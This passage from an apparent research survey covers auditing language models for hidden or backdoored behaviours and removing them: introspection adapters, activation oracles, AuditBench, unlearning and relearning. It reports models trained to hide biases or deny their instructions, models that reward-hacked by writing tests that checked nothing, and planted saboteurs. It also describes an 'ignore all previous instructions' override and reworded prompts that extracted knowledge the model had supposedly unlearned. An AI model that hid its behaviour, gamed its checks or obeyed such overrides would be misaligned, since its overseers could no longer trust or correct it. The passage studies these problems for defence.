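Goel, Kim and colleagues tried to make self-report reliable by training for it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025), they made 4,760 small weight changes Δᵢ to a model M. Each gave it a fondness for one topic, which appeared only after a secret code in the user's message. They then trained one LoRA adapter A to make the changed models name their topics, by minimizing

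L(A) = − average over i of ln p( yᵢ | q ; M + Δᵢ + A )

where q is the question "What topic were you trained on?" and yᵢ is the right answer. Training adjusts only A. Because the question and the adapter are the same for every model, the answers can differ only through Δᵢ, so A has to make the model put into words whatever Δᵢ has changed.

On 100 topics kept out of this training, the models' answers scored 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 when they were asked directly without it. The adapter was never given the secret codes that set off the behavior, and it worked almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character. But an adapter trained on hidden topics was useless for models that had learned news stories, and vice versa.

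Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained their adapter on a much wider range of behaviors, with about 600 models in six categories. They made most of these models by giving the original model a system prompt, collecting its answers and fine-tuning a copy on them without the prompt, which is very close to context distillation. They also added a training stage that favored accurate reports over invented ones.

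The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with this adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool in the same experiment. Shenoy and colleagues seem to have used the benchmark before Sheshadri and colleagues corrected an error in it, so their 59% is not comparable with the 58.0%. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. It also brought out 16 of the 52 biases in a copy of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to hide them, compared with 2 without the adapter. It never got the model to state the aim behind the biases, which was to score well with reward models.

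Building such an adapter normally requires the original model, because all of the practice models start from it. Shenoy and colleagues also tried making the practice models from two AuditBench models instead. With the resulting adapter, 8% and 10% of answers described the behavior already in those models, compared with 22% and 26% when the adapter was built from the clean original and 0% with no adapter. An auditor without the earlier model can therefore still get a signal this way, though a much weaker one.

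An auditor would also have to distinguish the real behavior from false reports. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that when a model has no hidden behavior, the adapter often makes one up, especially one from the adapter's own training. AuditBench doesn't measure this problem, because all of its models have implanted behaviors. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a test on ordinary Llama, which has none. When the model was questioned directly, an AI auditor read its answers and correctly concluded in only 8% of cases that it had no hidden quirk. The AI auditor usually reported that the model had a secret goal of keeping users engaged. Two other prompts raised the share of correct conclusions to about half.

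### Training a second model to read activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started from a copy of the model they wanted to examine. They put a question into it together with some placeholder tokens, and added an activation v from the examined model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

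h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from any layer are added at a suitable strength. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples. In each, the oracle had to describe the system prompt the examined model had been following, classify a text, or predict the words just before or after the place where the activations came from.

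All of these activations came from the original model, but the oracle could also read knowledge that later versions had gained from fine-tuning. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Because the oracle was trained partly on prompted behavior, this result suggests that prompted behavior and trained-in knowledge have something in common inside the model.

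In AuditBench, activation oracles were among the best of the internal tools. One document-trained model was skeptical of laws on AI, and the agent identified this in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle but only once with chat alone. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles make things up and give vague answers. They may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case an auditor learns nothing she couldn't have learned by reading the text.

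An auditor without the original model would have to train an oracle on the suspect model's activations, and that oracle could fail on the very concept she is looking for. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles that differ only in whether their training activations came from the original model or from one with a secret word, and it reports blind spots for particular concepts.

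### A document the model could recite

In late 2025, users recovered a text from a commercial model without using any of these tools. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*, Richard Weiss noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 kept producing fragments of a supposed "soul overview". He continued prompting until he had a document about the model's character, ethics and view of itself. The document was not part of the system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported that it ran to about 14,000 tokens.

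Models often invent system prompts when people ask for them, so Weiss had good reason to doubt the text. He regenerated one response ten times, and the only difference was a missing parenthetical remark. This showed that the model had a stable version of the text, but not that the version was correct. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who is listed first on the 2021 paper on context distillation, later confirmed that the document was real and that Anthropic had used it in training. She added that the recovered texts were mostly faithful but not always accurate, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 'Soul' Text Came From Internal Training Guide*.

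Outsiders cannot easily check the match more closely. Anthropic published the full document as Claude's "constitution" in January 2026, but it was more than twice as long as the text Weiss had recovered. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) gives its length as over 35,000 tokens. Some of the differences may be errors in the recovered text, and others may be later revisions.

An auditor probably couldn't recover an absorbed prompt this way. A model is very unlikely to repeat thousands of words almost identically unless it was trained to predict them, and a student model trained only on behavior is never trained on the wording of its instructions. At most, an auditor can get the student to describe its behavior in new words. The AuditBench models trained on conversations are a better guide to that case than Claude's constitution.

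Even with a perfect copy of such a document, an auditor would learn only what the company wanted. She would still have to test whether the model behaves that way.

### What makes a behavior easier or harder to find

The way a model was trained affects an audit's success at least as much as the auditor's choice of tool. In AuditBench, average success was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models distilled from transcripts and given the stronger training. This 29-point difference is larger than the 22.5-point difference between using chat alone and using the best tool.

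A behavior is also easier to confirm when it is frequent. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviors they hadn't planned, and found that some of their models would finish an answer and then write the user's next message. The cause was a mistake in the data for the stronger training against confession, where on average 11.2% of the examples ended with a user's message instead of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The habit of writing the user's message was easy to confirm because it appeared in a fifth of the transcripts. The scan also flagged other oddities, but these recurred in fewer than 1% of repeated attempts, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they were rare habits or chance.

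A hidden behavior may also be weaker than its creators intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. Only 7 showed their behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an untrained Qwen model. The paper's method uncovered the behavior in all seven, but behaviors that appear reliably when triggered are also the easiest to uncover.

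Training a model to deny its behavior makes the search even harder. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined two harmless models and three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model.

A developer can accidentally train a model to deny having instructions. Many system prompts tell the model to keep its instructions confidential, including the one used to generate AuditBench's transcripts. If the teacher follows that instruction in the training conversations, the student may learn the denial along with the other behaviors the prompt produces.

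## Can the behavior be switched off by an instruction, by steering or by editing the weights?

Once a model's owner knows about an unwanted behavior, they can try to stop it without further training. They can write an instruction against it, steer the activations while the model runs, subtract some of the weight changes made in training, or edit the component that seems to produce the behavior.

### Telling the model to stop

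An instruction against the behavior requires only access to the prompt, so even a customer can try one. It doesn't change the weights, and it works only to the extent that the model follows it over its training.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling the fine-tuned model to refuse such requests lowered the rate to 26.2%. They also told the original model to accept harmful requests, and it accepted 76.1% of them.

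In another of their experiments, forbidding the behavior didn't reduce it. The model trained on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks if a test function the model had written ran without an error. The model learned to write tests that checked nothing. It submitted a wrong solution with such a test in 49.8% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade this. The difference is within the spread of the results.

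Instructions against cheating can work much better than this. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an experiment on programming tasks in which stricter instructions cut cheating from over 85% to as low as 1%. Perhaps training had rewarded that cheating less directly. The same paper mentions an evaluation in which Claude Sonnet 4 always agreed to follow a procedure but never did. The owner should therefore test whether an instruction works rather than ask the model whether it will comply.

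How far a habit spreads to other prompts depends partly on the prompt used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained 120 models, covering four behaviors, 15 system prompts and two base models. The gap between a behavior's score under the training prompt and its average score under other prompts was larger when the training prompt had moved the original model's activations further from their usual state (correlation 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). Context distillation usually trains the student with no special prompt, which is as close to the usual state as possible. If the pattern holds there, a habit learned this way should persist under most prompts the owner might write.

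The same study also tested which tokens the behavior depended on, by replacing the trained model's activations at some tokens with the untrained model's. Narrow behaviors depended more on the tokens of the system prompt. Behaviors that had spread widely depended more on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation. This might be why a new system prompt often fails to stop a trained behavior.

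The wording of the instruction matters too. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave a Qwen model 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. If P₀ is the probability that the model gives the word without the instruction, the chance that it gives the word anyway is roughly

p = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

The failure rate is about 5% when P₀ is near 0 and 45% when P₀ is near 1, although individual prompts vary a lot around the curve. A prohibition therefore works worst against the strongest tendencies. In 27% of the failures, the instruction made the forbidden word more likely, and Rana suggests wordings that don't mention it. For the toy habit, "end every answer with a statement" might work better than "do not end with a question". That is a guess, because the experiment tested words the model already expected, not trained-in habits.

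An owner with access to the logits can also strengthen an instruction's effect. The method in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) multiplies the difference between the model's logits under the new system prompt and under the default one. It raised refusal rates on one test of off-topic requests by up to 45 percentage points.

### Instructions fade in long conversations

An instruction that works in the first answer may not work in the fiftieth. *SEQUOR* (2026) measured how well models kept to constraints over 50 turns, and accuracy fell even when there was only one constraint, set at the start. The size of the decline varies between models. In a pilot with 40 scenarios, *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) measured how often models still held to what a dialogue had established earlier:

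| Model | Turn 12 | Turn 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 82.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54% | 32.5% |

These studies didn't test an instruction against a deliberately trained habit. But *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gradually forgot a user's constraints and returned to their default way of answering. Context distillation makes the habit part of that default, so it would probably return after an instruction had suppressed it. *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift as a random process that stays within bounds, so the decline need not continue forever.

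Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brings compliance back to 90–100%, according to *Instruction Capacity* (2026). A scaffold could do this automatically at every turn, but the owner would have to pay for the extra text, even though the developer may have trained the behavior in to make prompts shorter.

### Steering against the habit

Steering requires access to the model's activations and a direction in them that corresponds to the habit. It doesn't change the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can turn the steering off.

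The broadest comparison of steering with prompting is by Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, a study also known as *What Can We Actually Steer?* They tried to produce 50 behaviors in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They followed the persona-vector recipe to get a direction for each behavior. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behavior:

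| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Typical characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering gave mixed results on the remaining type, style and format. It produced double spacing easily but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a general disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play Marie Curie. They describe fine-tuning as a third method but give no scores for it, so their results can't be used to compare steering with training.

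Steered answers were much less coherent and relevant than prompted ones. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance to the question averaged 44.0 and about 80. As the steering got stronger, most behaviors increased up to a moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The averages cover strengths from 1 to 20, so tuning the strength carefully would presumably do less damage. An owner would have to find the right strength by trial and error, because the distance between the two groups of activations used to compute a vector did not predict how well the vector would work (correlation −0.045).

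All of these tests added a behavior, whereas the owner wants to remove one. The *Delta-Crosscoder* experiments suggest that removal is harder, since adding a direction caused misalignment more reliably than subtracting the direction removed it. A closing question is also a matter of format, and steering is least predictable for format. If the vector represents questions in general, subtracting it could also stop a booking agent from asking for travel dates.

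Steering may also weaken over long conversations. The trained steering method in *DIAL* (2026) changes the activations at every token, but its effect still weakened over ten turns. Training on longer texts reduced the decline.

### Subtracting what training changed

The owner can also change the weights permanently, so that no extra program has to run. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues treat steering and fine-tuning as versions of the same operation, since both can be written as changes to the weights. They propose measuring separately how far an intervention moves the model toward or away from a behavior and how coherent and useful its answers remain.

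The simplest permanent change is to subtract what training added. It requires the weights from before and after training:

θ_new = θ_trained − a · (θ_trained − θ_original)

If a is 0, nothing changes. If a is 1, the result is exactly the original model, and values in between mix the two. For a LoRA adapter, setting a to 1 is the same as removing the adapter.

The idea comes from task arithmetic. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues called the difference τ = θ_trained − θ_original a task vector. To make the language model GPT-2 less toxic, they fine-tuned a copy on toxic comments, which made 57% of its outputs toxic. Then they subtracted λτ, a positive multiple of the task vector, from the original weights. Because θ_original − λτ equals θ_trained − (1 + λ)τ, this is the formula above with a = 1 + λ, which is greater than 1.

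The resulting model produced toxic text 0.8% of the time, down from 4.8% for the original. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting in a random direction had no effect. Training directly against the toxic comments also removed the toxicity, but it raised perplexity above ten billion, so the model no longer worked.

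This copy had learned only the unwanted behavior, but an owner's model has usually learned something useful in the same training run. Suppose training taught a travel agent both to book trips and to end every answer with a question, and that two numbers summarize the change, the first for the strength of the booking skill and the second for the strength of the habit. Training moves them from (0, 0) in the original model to (4, 2). The agent books reliably if the first number is at least 3, and it asks its closing question if the second is at least 1.

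| a | Skill and habit | Books reliably? | Ends with a question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 2) | yes | yes |
| 0.25 | (3, 1.5) | yes | yes |
| 0.6 | (1.6, 0.8) | no | no |
| 1 | (0, 0) | no | no |

No value of a removes the habit and keeps the skill, because removing the habit takes a value above 0.5 and the skill is lost above 0.25.

The owner could instead train another copy of the original model only to end its answers with questions, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the agent's. If the change is (0.5, 2), the agent ends at (3.5, 0), which keeps the skill and removes the habit. But if learning the habit also involves much of what the agent uses for booking, the change might be (2, 2), and the agent would end at (2, 0), where it can no longer book reliably.

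*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) supports the toy result by proving that, for simplified classification tasks, subtracting a task's vector can remove that task when the others are unrelated to it or contradict it. When tasks overlap, removing the shared part from the task vector before subtraction may help. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) did this for toxicity, and accuracy on other tasks fell less as it used more task vectors to identify the shared part.

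Subtracting one behavior can damage others even when each has its own task vector. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on a robot model that could perform ten tasks, such as opening a drawer. For each task, they trained a copy of the base model on that task alone and subtracted the resulting weight change from the ten-task model. Five tasks could be suppressed while a fair share of the others survived. Three resisted suppression at the standard strength, and suppressing the remaining two made the other tasks fail as well.

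They then tuned the edit strength for the five successful cases and tested them from new starting positions. After each edit, the robot failed all 20 attempts at the removed task. However, it kept an average of only 52% of its normal success rate on the nine other tasks, with a range of 4% to 78% across the edits. Four of the five edits reduced the success rate on at least one unrelated task to zero. The average similarity between task vectors did not explain the differences.

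Removing two tasks together was worse, cutting success on the remaining tasks to 10%, and with three or more removed the robot could do nothing. Removing several of the 28 behaviors that the *Harness-Zero* student had absorbed might cause the same problem. Language models may tolerate such edits better than robots do, though, because a robot has to get a long series of movements right and one bad movement can ruin the rest.

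### Editing the place where a behavior seems to be

If subtracting everything does too much damage, a possible alternative is to find the responsible component and edit only that. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

The researchers located each fact with causal tracing. For example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" lowered that probability to 0.001. The researchers then copied activations from the run without noise into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. If this raises the probability of "Seattle" again, those layers carry information about the fact.

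They also tried to overwrite each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to one matrix in a chosen layer. If editing works best where a fact is located, the edits should have succeeded more often at layers with a strong tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

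ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably came from that one layer, and there may have been little left for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, so the lack of variation with ROME doesn't explain away the result.

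These results suggest that a change at one layer can override information from other layers. If so, an edit can work without changing the place where the fact is stored. This is convenient for someone who only wants to suppress the fact, but it means that a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact has been erased.

Facts are also simpler than habits, and none of the work described here repeats this comparison for a habit trained in from a prompt. The robot experiments give some indirect evidence. When Wang, Guo and colleagues restricted the subtraction to one group of neighboring layers in the language part of the model, the robot kept 91% of its success at the task they wanted to remove. No group of layers they tried was enough on its own. The restricted edit was also smaller, so it may have failed because of its size rather than its location.

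Zhao, Wu and colleagues found that replacing activations in the middle layers could greatly reduce some trained behaviors. This shows where the behavior can be interrupted while the model runs, but given the results for facts, the weights in those layers may not be the best ones to edit.

### Can behaviors be changed one at a time?

All of these methods assume that the owner can change one behavior without changing the others. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how much changing one behavior affects another in *Behavioral Couplings*. They trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After this training, the models showed neither trait.

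They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that showed only one of the traits, such as the rubber-duck style. Across three characters and two models, the other trait also appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to bring it out. Models that had never seen the documents didn't show it after the same fine-tuning. Training on a similar but different trait, such as explaining science like a teacher, brought it out in at most 10% of answers.

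The link also worked without further training. System prompts that asked only for the first trait brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers, and steering toward the first brought it out in up to 90%. The obvious explanation is that the two steering vectors overlap. Hahm and colleagues therefore took the vector v₁ for the first trait and removed the part that lay along the vector v₂ for the second:

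v₁′ = v₁ − ( v₁ · v₂ / ‖v₂‖² ) v₂

For example, if v₁ is (3, 4) and v₂ is (1, 0), the corrected vector is (0, 4), which has no component along v₂. Steering with the corrected vectors still brought out the second trait in up to 60% to 80% of answers, depending on the character. Steering along one direction can therefore affect both behaviors even after the model's owner has separated the two directions.

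Links can also form in a chain. When one set of documents connected the duck style with discouraging friendships, and another connected discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, training the duck style alone led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers. No document mentioned the duck style and whisky together, so someone searching the training data for an explanation could easily miss the connection.

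These experiments all strengthened a behavior, so they don't show whether removing the duck style would also remove the hostility to friendships. The links also came from documents written to create them. The results still matter to an owner who replaces a habit instead of just suppressing it. If she gets rid of closing questions by giving the model a new manner, the model may also pick up whatever it associates with that manner.

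Training can remove one linked behavior and keep the other, though. Before training the first trait, Hahm and colleagues trained the model to be less likely to give answers showing the second. The model then learned the first trait as usual, and the second never appeared in their tests. But they had to know which behavior to remove. They suggest looking for such links by prompting. Before retraining anything, the owner could ask the model to adopt the new manner and check what else changes.

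## When a behavior is trained away, is it gone?

An owner who doesn't want to rely on instructions, steering or edits can train the model again until the behavior stops. For the toy habit, she would fine-tune the model on answers that end with a statement. The habit would probably disappear from the model's answers, but to judge whether it had also left the weights, she would need to run a relearning test and compare the result with that of a model that never had the habit.

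Most relearning tests have dealt with knowledge and abilities, such as reading Korean. Prompts mostly install dispositions, which are tendencies to use abilities the model already has, and researchers have tested dispositions much less.

### The same outputs from different weights

Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design, which they call the oracle, on only the English. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models were almost indistinguishable.

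They also trained a third model on the oracle's outputs in the same way, but from random weights. Then they retrained all three on Korean. The formerly bilingual model recovered it quickly, while the model started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the unwanted ability was multiplication and division.

Both students had learned to give the same outputs, so the difference must come from the weights they started with. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the strength of a behavior is s = g·m, where m is the machinery behind it (here, knowledge of Korean) and g is a gate that sets how much of it reaches the output. Each training step increases s by changing both numbers along the gradient:

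g ← g + 0.1·m,  m ← m + 0.1·g

A model that knows Korean but suppresses it might have m = 10 and g = 0. One step of retraining raises g to 1 and s from 0 to 10. A model that never learned Korean might have m = g = 0.1. Each step multiplies both by 1.1, so s takes 37 steps to reach 10. Before retraining, s is 0 in the first model and 0.01 in the second, so a test of their outputs would hardly distinguish them. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows why correcting a model's outputs may leave it one step away from its old behavior.

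Owners normally don't have an oracle to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the Korean with standard unlearning methods, then trained a randomly initialized model on the suppressed model's outputs. The new model learned English and was much more resistant to relearning Korean than the suppressed model. In some cases it was nearly as resistant as a model that had never seen the unwanted material. Results were worse when the unlearning method had also damaged the wanted skills, because the new model was then trained on the damaged model's outputs.

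In context distillation, the student usually starts as a copy of the teacher, so its weights contain whatever the teacher's weights contain, even if its outputs never show it.

### Damaging a model and repairing it

Starting from random weights means training a whole model again. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which only partly destroys the old weights. After suppressing the unwanted ability, they make a damaged copy of the model:

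θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.30 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.218. If α is 0, the model stays as it was, and if α and β are both 1, it starts again from random weights. The researchers then train the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model until it reaches at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted task.

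More damage made the model more resistant to relearning, but it also took more compute to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. The size of the noise mattered less, and shrinking the weights alone could also work.

At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as training a new model on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the original training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. This makes UNDO practical where filtering isn't, but even 60% of the computation needed to train a model is a lot to use for removing one ability.

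UNDO worked less well on a more realistic problem, removing knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. It slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

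A removal method that takes little compute and also survives retraining may not exist. The same weights serve many abilities, so removing one thoroughly means rebuilding structure that the others use, and more rebuilding takes more compute. Damaging the network also doesn't guarantee that the ability is erased. The amount of damage needed probably depends on the model and the ability, so the owner would still have to run a relearning test after repairing the model.

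### Looking at the weights directly

In very small networks, researchers can check what is left by reading the weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to decide whether a list of true-or-false inputs satisfies a formula such as

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈) or …

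Each bracket is a clause that represents one piece of knowledge. After training, the first layer's weights show which inputs belong to which clause.

Kodama and colleagues made the networks forget a clause in three ways. They trained a network to get the clause wrong (gradient ascent), subtracted a task vector, or trained a student to imitate the network using only data without the clause. Then they measured how far the weights for the clause had turned, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means an unrelated one. They also counted how many passes through the retraining data it took until the network recognized the clause 80% of the time, stopping after 60:

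| Method | Change in the clause's weights | Retrained on the clause | Retrained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 passes | 37 passes (54% of runs never got there) |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 passes | 14 passes (17% never got there) |
| New student | 0.99–1.01 | 17 passes | never |

The first two methods had hardly changed the clause's weights, and the clause often came back even when the retraining data didn't include it. To find out why, Kodama and colleagues measured how much of the change during retraining lay along the same line as the earlier edit. The share averaged between 0.91 and 1.00, whereas a random change to the weights for a four-input clause would average about 0.42. Training on the other clauses had apparently reversed the edit. The student's 17 passes are harder to interpret, because the comparison doesn't include a network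 that had never learned the clause.

Language models can recover knowledge in a similar way. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment in which a little harmless, loosely related text brought back material that models had supposedly unlearned. The paper's proposed theory of this effect covers only knowledge gained in fine-tuning, which is also how a model absorbs a prompt. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn, during unlearning, to suppress knowledge that stays intact. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a memorized secret returned within one to three training steps after edits to the weights, compared with two for the unedited model.

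### A refusal prompt trained into the weights

Context distillation can also be used for unlearning. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a system prompt telling it to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. They then trained a copy without the prompt to match the prompted model's 1,000 highest logits for the first token of each answer. They matched only the first token because an answer that opens with "Unfortunately" will usually continue as a refusal.

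Training used 100 questions about the books and 100 about other subjects. Afterwards, the average word overlap between the student's answers and the correct ones fell from 40.0 to 6.0 on 500 questions about the books. The student's score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 61.5%, but its word overlap on other questions fell from 84.3 to 78.3.

Zhong and colleagues then added an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. The prompted teacher's score on the book questions rose from 4.5 to 37.6, but the student's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3, which showed that the refusal had moved from the prompt into the weights. But the student still had the knowledge. When the researchers reworded the questions as academic research or fan fiction, it revealed the answer in 35.6% of attempts. Models trained with three other unlearning methods did so slightly more often, in 37.5% to 43.9% of attempts.

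*DUET* tests its student model only against prompts, never against retraining, although it discusses other researchers' relearning experiments. It also acknowledges how hard it is to tell whether a model has forgotten something or merely refuses to talk about it. The student started as a copy of a model that knew the books, so the results of Lee and colleagues suggest that retraining would bring the knowledge back quickly.

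*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared models trained to refuse certain questions with models that had gone through standard unlearning. After retraining on sentences with a similar structure, the refusing models recovered almost completely within a few steps, while the others recovered less. So if a developer has trained a safety prompt into a model, a little further training might remove the refusals.

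### Training away a disposition

Researchers have worried for some time that bad dispositions would survive further training. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) described models whose deceptive behavior persisted through safety training, and *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) raised a similar concern. More recent results are less discouraging.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested two dispositions in GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion weights. They trained one copy on 2,000 exam questions, 80% of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, until it often followed such hints. To measure this, they took the questions it answered correctly without a hint and counted how many it switched to the hinted wrong answer when given one. They trained another copy on insecure code, which made it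 broadly misaligned.

They then tried to train these behaviors away, and afterwards retrained the models on the kind of data that had caused them:

| Stage | Followed hints | Gave misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| After the bad training | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| After fine-tuning on good answers | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| The same model after 2,000 bad examples | 35.5% | 7.2% |
| After PEARL | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| The same model after 2,000 bad examples | 21.8% | under 2% |

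PEARL is a form of reinforcement learning that He and colleagues developed. They collect bad answers from the misbehaving model, cut them off at random points and have the model continue from there. They reward continuations that recover. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that has begun to improve rarely produces these bad partial answers, so it gets little practice at recovering from them. For the toy habit, the model might be given a complete answer followed by the word "Would" and have to finish the new sentence as a statement.

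PEARL compares each continuation only with others from the same starting point, so that easy starts don't dominate the training. It held up better than ordinary reinforcement learning against training on insecure code, even when both methods used 24 attempts per prompt. After training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 14.8% of the time, while the PEARL model stayed under 2%. On a smaller Qwen model, however, fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against training on 2,000 examples with hints.

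The model seems to have relearned hint-following more slowly than it first learned it. Training on 2,000 examples initially raised the rate at which it followed hints from 26.1% to 70.3%. After the fine-tuning repair, the same number of examples raised the rate only from 5.9% to 35.5%. If the training settings were comparable, this is the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found for Korean.

Slow retraining still doesn't show that the repair erased the habit. The repaired model followed hints much less often than the original model had, so the repair must have taught it to resist them. Retraining had to overcome this resistance, which would slow it down whether or not the old habit was still in the weights. For a fairer comparison, He and colleagues could give the original model the same repair training, then train both models to follow hints.

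Some of the habit of following hints also returned without any bad examples. After training on 6,000 reasoning problems unrelated to hints, the fine-tuned model followed hints 11.1% of the time, up from 5.9%, and the PEARL model did so 4.1% of the time, up from 2.0%. The broad misalignment barely changed.

These results don't overturn the older ones on sleeper agents. He and colleagues knew what triggered the hint-following, so they could write training examples that contained the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do that.

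### Automated repairs

Finding a way to suppress a known disposition is also becoming cheaper. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods against ten failures in small open models:

- giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs
- complying with disguised harmful requests
- obeying instructions hidden in data
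- seeking power
- deceiving
- making unsupported claims
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting flaws in how a goal is measured
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. For every benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method covered:

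closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method makes no progress on even one of them. They rejected methods that significantly reduced general abilities. They also tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations run by the auditing program Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

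For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the humans could not. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat.

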